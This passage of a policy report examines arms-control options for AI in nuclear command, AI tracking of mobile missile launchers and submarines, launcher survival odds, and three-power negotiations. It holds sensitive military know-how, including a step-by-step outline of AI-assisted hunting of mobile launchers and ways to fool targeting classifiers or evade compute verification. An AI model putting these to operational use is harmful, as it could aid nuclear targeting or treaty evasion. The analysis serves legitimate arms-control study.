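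Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs without limiting them, so that each had warning of what the other was building. If inspectors discovered a secret run only after the model was finished and copied, they would learn of the model too late to provide that warning. A model can also become more capable without another training run, for example when its owner gives it more computing time to reason about each answer.

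#### Why this does not work for a drone

A drone's target-recognition software takes far less computing to train than a large language model. Suppose one chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. A training run of 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold for extra duties under the European Union's AI law, would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month. Training a small model to recognise vehicles might take 10²⁰ calculations, which eight chips could do in about nine hours. These chips would fit in a cupboard, and their power use would not stand out in an office building.

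Once a model is trained, a technician can copy it onto thousands of drones. Each drone runs the model on its own processor without contacting a data centre, so neither a tap there nor a registry of large chips would reveal how the drone uses it. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and note that "small-scale AI may often suffice" for narrow military uses.

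Hardware checks are more useful for hacking agents and planning assistants, since these often depend on large models. A government could require tests of such a model before anyone deployed it widely. But the tests would not reveal whether an army later connected it to a missile-warning system, and one copy serving a command centre would need only a few chips.

### What has worked and what still has to be built

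The methods that a treaty on AI training would need most are the least mature, according to Ansari. Counters built into chips to measure how much computing the chips do could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. Companies are building related tools to protect customers' data, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that industry will reach the security that states demand in arms control.

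Governments could start testing the methods before they agree on any limits. Daley points to a group of scientists who spent two decades developing techniques that negotiators later wrote into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national tests. Baker is fairly optimistic that, with preparation, verifying large-scale AI development could be no harder than nuclear verification was, but this optimism does not extend to small military models.

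In the table below, confidence means the likelihood that a rival would recognise a serious violation in time to respond. The ratings are rough judgements and apply only if the three powers have agreed to the obligation.

| Obligation | Evidence from methods already in use | Evidence from methods proposed or at an early stage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Intelligence, defectors, limited visits to warning centres | Approval logs, demonstrations of launch procedures | Low, even with the proposed methods |
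| No interference with NC3 | Each side's monitoring of its own networks and satellites | Protected records of what AI agents did | Medium for detecting disruption, low for proving who ordered it |
| Encounter rules | Radar tracks, video, annual reviews | Observation of drone exercises, shared tamper-evident recordings | High for distance and manoeuvres, low for whether a person or software chose them |
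| Testing standards | Exchanges of documents, expert visits | Tests in front of foreign officers, proofs that the tested software is in use | Low now, medium if visitors can choose what to test |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Satellite counts of large drones, examination of captured ones | Verification zones, software hashes, approval logs | Medium for the number of large drones, low for how they choose targets |
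| Limits on large training runs | Satellite images of data centres, intelligence, inspections of buildings | Chip registries, network taps, training records | Low now, medium to high at declared sites if the tools work, lower for hidden ones |

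## Whether coordinated limits would strengthen or weaken nuclear deterrence

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of research by the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways states protect their nuclear weapons so they can retaliate. States put missiles in hardened silos, hide them on trucks and submarines, and build more than an enemy could destroy. AI mainly threatens the hidden missiles. An agreement that kept them hidden would strengthen deterrence, while one that exposed them or stopped a state from protecting them would weaken it.

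### How AI could find hidden weapons

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile between hiding places. If one left its base an hour ago at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres. An attacker might look for it in these steps:

1. Software rules out places the launcher could not reach or hide in. If that removes 98% of the area, 100 square kilometres remain.
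2. A radar satellite, which can see through clouds, scans the rest, and an image-recognition program marks objects of the right size.
3. Another program compares these objects with intercepted radio signals and with the routes launchers took in past exercises.
4. A drone follows the most likely object and keeps sending its position to the attacking force.

Analysts could locate one launcher without AI, but AI might let them locate a hundred at once, fast enough for the positions to be useful.

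Submarines are hard to find because radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol. AI could then suggest where to search and help track them. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, tried to train AI to track submarines better than people do.

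### The dispute over counterforce

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it easier to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. They calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. They consider mobile missiles harder targets but expect better sensors to keep making them more vulnerable. They also point out that submarines have not always stayed hidden, since at times during the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

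The sceptics reply that an attacker who finds a launcher must still hit it, and the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, that accounts for this movement. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 7 kilometres in ten minutes. To be confident of destroying one launcher, the attacker would need three of the US Navy's larger warheads or five of its smaller ones. A hundred launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 of the roughly 1,770 warheads that the United States deploys. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher. Even conventional weapons might work if fired from a few minutes away.

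Nuclear and AI specialists at the RAND workshops behind the study disagreed about whether AI could track launchers well enough. A group of mostly nuclear experts thought it could. Another group, which included a leading AI researcher, thought the defender could use machine learning to deceive the attacker's system. The defender might paint or cover its launchers so that the software misclassified them, or build decoys that the software classified as launchers.

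Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. They made their case in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, stresses that the ocean is vast and noisy and that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. Mobile missiles can be hidden using tunnels, camouflage and darkness, and their owner can attack the satellites that look for them.

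Poor data add to the attacker's difficulties. AI can learn a rival's peacetime habits from years of images, but the rival can change those habits on the first day of a crisis. Underwater drones also need power and a way to report what they hear. Horowitz points out that better algorithms alone will not solve these problems.

By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI could speed up research and development enough to change this by the mid-2030s. If AI helped to invent better batteries, sensors and missiles, the physical obstacles might shrink too. This forecast is about technology nobody has built, but it is a reason not to assume that today's hiding places for nuclear weapons will stay safe.

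For now, those who doubt that a disarming attack would work have the better case, but the search for launchers could still do harm. Geist and Lohn warn that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works, because neither side can be sure what it would do. Russia and China might disperse their missiles or plan to launch them earlier because of a system that would have failed.

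### What happens to a hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker's chance rises to 99%, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

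A 99% chance of finding and destroying each launcher is difficult to achieve. The attacker would need, for example, a 99.5% chance of finding it and a 99.5% chance of destroying it once found.

| Chance of finding and destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives, if outcomes are independent | Chance that none survives, if all share the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|
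| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |

The last column shows the most extreme correlation, in which the attacker destroys either every launcher or none. This might happen if all the launchers used a radio that gave away their positions. In the 90% case, the average number of survivors is still ten, but the attack now disarms the country nine times out of ten. One time in ten, all 100 launchers survive, perhaps because a new decoy fooled the one AI model the attacker relied on.

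Real outcomes would lie somewhere between these extremes, and neither side could measure where. An attacker who assumed independence could badly misjudge how many missiles would be fired in retaliation.

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an "optimistic" school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. That is plausible in peacetime, but in a crisis the country with the launchers may pay more attention to the 37% chance of losing them all, and feel pressure to fire first.

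Missile defences and submarines would change the result. If the attacker's missile defences could stop half of the surviving missiles, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 37% to about 60%, assuming one missile per launcher. If the defending country also had two submarines at sea, and the attacker had a 50% chance of sinking each, the chance of destroying the entire nuclear force would fall from 37% to 9%.

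### How coordination could backfire

#### Transparency could expose a command system

If China told the United States how it uses AI to detect missiles, American engineers might learn how to fool the system. Geist and Lohn describe an attacker that finds a pattern of launches an enemy's AI would classify as harmless. The attacker might then believe, rightly or wrongly, that it could strike without being noticed in time. The same conflict between transparency and security makes military AI hard to inspect.

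The reply is that governments can share much less than a design. Qi, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants a channel with the narrow purpose of finding out whether an AI anomaly is real, faked, contained or spreading. Each message would cover:

- when the anomaly happened and which sector it affected
- how sure the sender is about who caused it
- any signs that someone faked it
- what the sender has done to contain it

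A government could give this information without explaining how its warning system works, though even the name of the affected sector might be sensitive. Geist and Lohn add that engineers should design such AI to remain secure even if an enemy obtains the algorithm. A military that depends on keeping its general method secret would be vulnerable with or without an agreement.

#### A ban on automation could remove a reassurance

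A state may fear decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders before they can order retaliation. Automatic retaliation removes the benefit of such an attack. It could also make leaders more patient. Supporters of Perimeter, the Soviet system that passes launch authority to a bunker crew, argued that a leader who doubted a warning could switch the system on and wait instead of launching at once.

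Some Americans have made a similar case. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving presidents too little time, and that the United States should develop an automated response system of its own.

The argument for automatic retaliation depends on how often the system would launch by mistake. If a state faced a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a decapitation attack, and automatic retaliation halved that chance, the system would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. It would reduce the risk of nuclear war only if it started one by mistake less often than that. To be 95% confident of such a low error rate from experience alone, the military would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false launch.

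Geist and Lohn also warn that a threat of large, automatic retaliation may be ideal for deterring a surprise attack but is very dangerous in a crisis, when leaders move forces around to send signals. If the system were secret, it would still carry the risk of accidents but would not deter an attack.

A state that fears a strike that kills its leaders has safer options than automating launch. It can put more weapons on submarines, build several separate command posts, or decide in advance which officers take over if the leaders die. Giving officers that authority risks unauthorised use, but they can still question a false alarm. The Lima pledge of human control would allow all of these measures.

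Experts disagree about whether leaders would want full automation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over important decisions, and notes that China reserves nuclear launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. Horowitz thinks such leaders might instead welcome software that replaces officers they do not trust. He expects states confident in their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI. Insecure states, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation and less willing to promise human control.

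#### Limits could fall on one side

A ban on using AI to track mobile launchers would disadvantage the United States more than China, because American forces are better at tracking them and China relies on its launchers to retaliate. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes Beijing's aim as "asymmetric strategic stability", in which a smaller Chinese arsenal can survive a full nuclear attack and still retaliate. The same study finds that Chinese strategists increasingly worry about whether their forces could do this.

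A ban on unmanned nuclear weapons would constrain Russia more than the United States. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, which Geist and Lohn interpret as a last resort against American counterforce and missile defence. The United States decided against an unmanned version of its new nuclear bomber, the B-21, so it would give up little.

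Cuts in warheads or launchers could also affect countries unequally. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, reducing the force from 100 launchers to 50 would raise the chance that none survives from 37% to about 60%, while expanding it to 200 would lower that chance to 13%. This is why the Belfer Center warns that cutting nuclear weapons without limiting improvements in conventional missiles and sensors could make war more likely. It expects countries that are behind in these technologies to resist such cuts, which fits China's refusal to join talks on them.

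Governments could limit where threatening forces go rather than what their software can do. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements that would keep weapons suited to a disarming attack at a certain distance from mobile launchers. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes five minutes to cover 75 kilometres, and a launcher on the road can move about 3 kilometres in that time. A missile fired from 450 kilometres away takes half an hour to arrive, and the launcher can move 20 kilometres.

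Such zones would most help protect launchers near a coast or border. Many Chinese launchers are deep inland, where distance already protects them. The United States would also want exceptions so that it could threaten North Korea's missiles, and China would worry that the same forces could be used against it.

Lieber and Press would object that restraint gains the United States little, because its forces need better sensors and precise missiles for conventional wars. Rivals will therefore feel threatened even if the United States never intends to attack their nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against banning sensors, but a weaker one against a distance rule, which would let the United States keep its sensors and missiles and still give its rival more time.

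#### An agreement could encourage risks

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that confidence in avoiding nuclear war can make smaller conflicts more likely. For example, China might harass American drones more often if it expected a hotline to stop any clash from spreading. The idea dates from the Cold War, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers such debates still valuable for thinking about AI.

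A hotline that halved the chance of a clash escalating would reduce the overall danger unless it caused the number of clashes to double or more. The Soviet-American rules for ships offer some reassurance, since collisions and near-collisions became rarer under them. But those were rules of conduct, so they are weaker evidence of what a hotline alone would do.

Officials might also trust a signed agreement too much and stop looking for violations. According to War on the Rocks, negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Governments can guard against both problems by continuing to collect intelligence, testing the channels regularly and planning in case the other side breaks its word.

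#### Which measures limit no capability

Dialogues and incident channels do not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, as War on the Rocks points out. They therefore avoid the problem of unequal limits and leave a state's means of retaliation alone. The more a measure restricts, the more ways it has to weaken deterrence:

| Measure | What it limits | How it could weaken deterrence |
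|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and incident notices | Nothing | Encourages risk-taking, or reveals a little about command systems |
| Rules for encounters | Behaviour near the other side | Gives false confidence if one side ignores the rules |
| Human approval of nuclear use | Fully automatic launch | Worries a state that fears decapitation |
| Keep-out zones | Where forces may go | Makes it harder for the United States to threaten smaller nuclear powers |
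| A ban on AI that tracks launchers | A military capability | Costs the leading side most, and others can hardly verify it |

Keep-out zones could also do the most good, because they would directly protect retaliatory forces. A hotline does not change an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher, whether that chance is 90% or 99%.

### Two countries or three

Starting with the United States and China has practical advantages. They already have a leaders' statement on human control and an AI dialogue, and they are not at war with each other. Including Russia would add the dispute over its war in Ukraine to the talks. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to agree first and then encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt the same principle. He denies that this would create a "G2" in which Washington and Beijing set rules for everyone.

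The case for including Russia from the start rests on how the three arsenals interact. According to CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the change from two leading nuclear powers to three makes the nuclear order more volatile. Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* that any two of the three could together gain the ability to win with a first strike on the third.

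If two attackers each have an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, together they have a 99% chance of destroying any given one (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). Compared with an attack by one of them, the average number of surviving launchers falls from ten to one, and the chance that none survives rises from 1 in 38,000 to 37%. A force that is safe against either rival alone may therefore be unsafe against a joint attack. Such an attack is a remote danger, because Russia and China would have to trust each other with their most secret plans. But American planners who take it seriously will want more weapons, which would give Russia and China reason to respond.

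A deal between only the United States and China could also unsettle Russia. If the United States agreed to keep tracking drones away from Chinese submarines, it could move those drones closer to Russian submarines. Russia has helped China to build a missile warning system, so Russian officials might also worry about what Chinese experts tell American ones. A simple channel for discussing incidents would give them much less cause for concern.

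American allies have different fears. Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If Washington limited its ability to destroy Chinese or North Korean missiles, they might doubt that it would risk defending them. Geist and Lohn quote Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, who thought that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that the Europeans needed 95% to feel safe. Consulting allies before agreeing to a keep-out zone would slow the talks, but surprising them might lead some to consider acquiring their own nuclear weapons.

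The number of parties can depend on the measure. The United States and China can agree on notices, rules for encounters and exchanges on testing without harming Russia, in a form that Russia could later adopt. Limits on tracking or on nuclear forces need all three countries, because each judges its safety against both of the others. Russia has long wanted British and French weapons included in nuclear talks, which could raise the number of parties to five.

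### What the experts recommend

American experts range from those who want binding restraints to those who want none. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns of a more dangerous era unless governments agree on new restraints. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, would accept modest constraints on American AI in exchange for constraints on China's. Horowitz prefers confidence-building measures, including the autonomous-incidents agreement he proposed with Scharre and a promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launches.

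MacCarthy and Schonander, who oppose bargaining over limits, want each country to adopt the safety measures it finds useful, whether or not the other does the same. They see the Lima statement as a model, since neither leader's policy depended on the other's promise. This approach avoids many arguments about fairness, but it cannot produce measures such as a keep-out zone, which the United States would have little reason to adopt without getting something in return.

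Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce and avoid reducing its arsenal. Peters goes further and wants it to use more offensive options and missile defence to abandon mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other. Both policies might protect Americans if deterrence failed, but they would also give China and Russia stronger reasons to build more missiles, launch them sooner or automate their retaliation. The launcher figures are a reason not to rely on such policies, since even a 99% success rate against each launcher would probably leave at least one to fire back.

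Chinese experts put more weight on promises about nuclear use. Qi thinks a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would help keep the nuclear balance stable as AI improves reconnaissance. The United States has always refused to make such a pledge, partly to reassure its allies, and China could not be sure that Washington would keep it in a war. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and possibly undesirable, because AI may also make them safer. He proposes that experts divide the process of using nuclear weapons into steps and look for red lines both sides could accept.

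The Russian debate has focused more on protecting Russia's own forces. Geist and Lohn describe military analysts arguing fiercely in the Russian press about how vulnerable those forces are to American technology. Moscow has responded with new weapons, including Poseidon and Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that Russia might have to launch before an attack arrived. In talks, Russian officials usually want to discuss missile defence and long-range conventional weapons along with nuclear ones. The calculations support including both, because either can reduce the number of missiles that get through. But negotiating over everything Russia fears would take far longer than negotiating an agreement to report a runaway AI agent.
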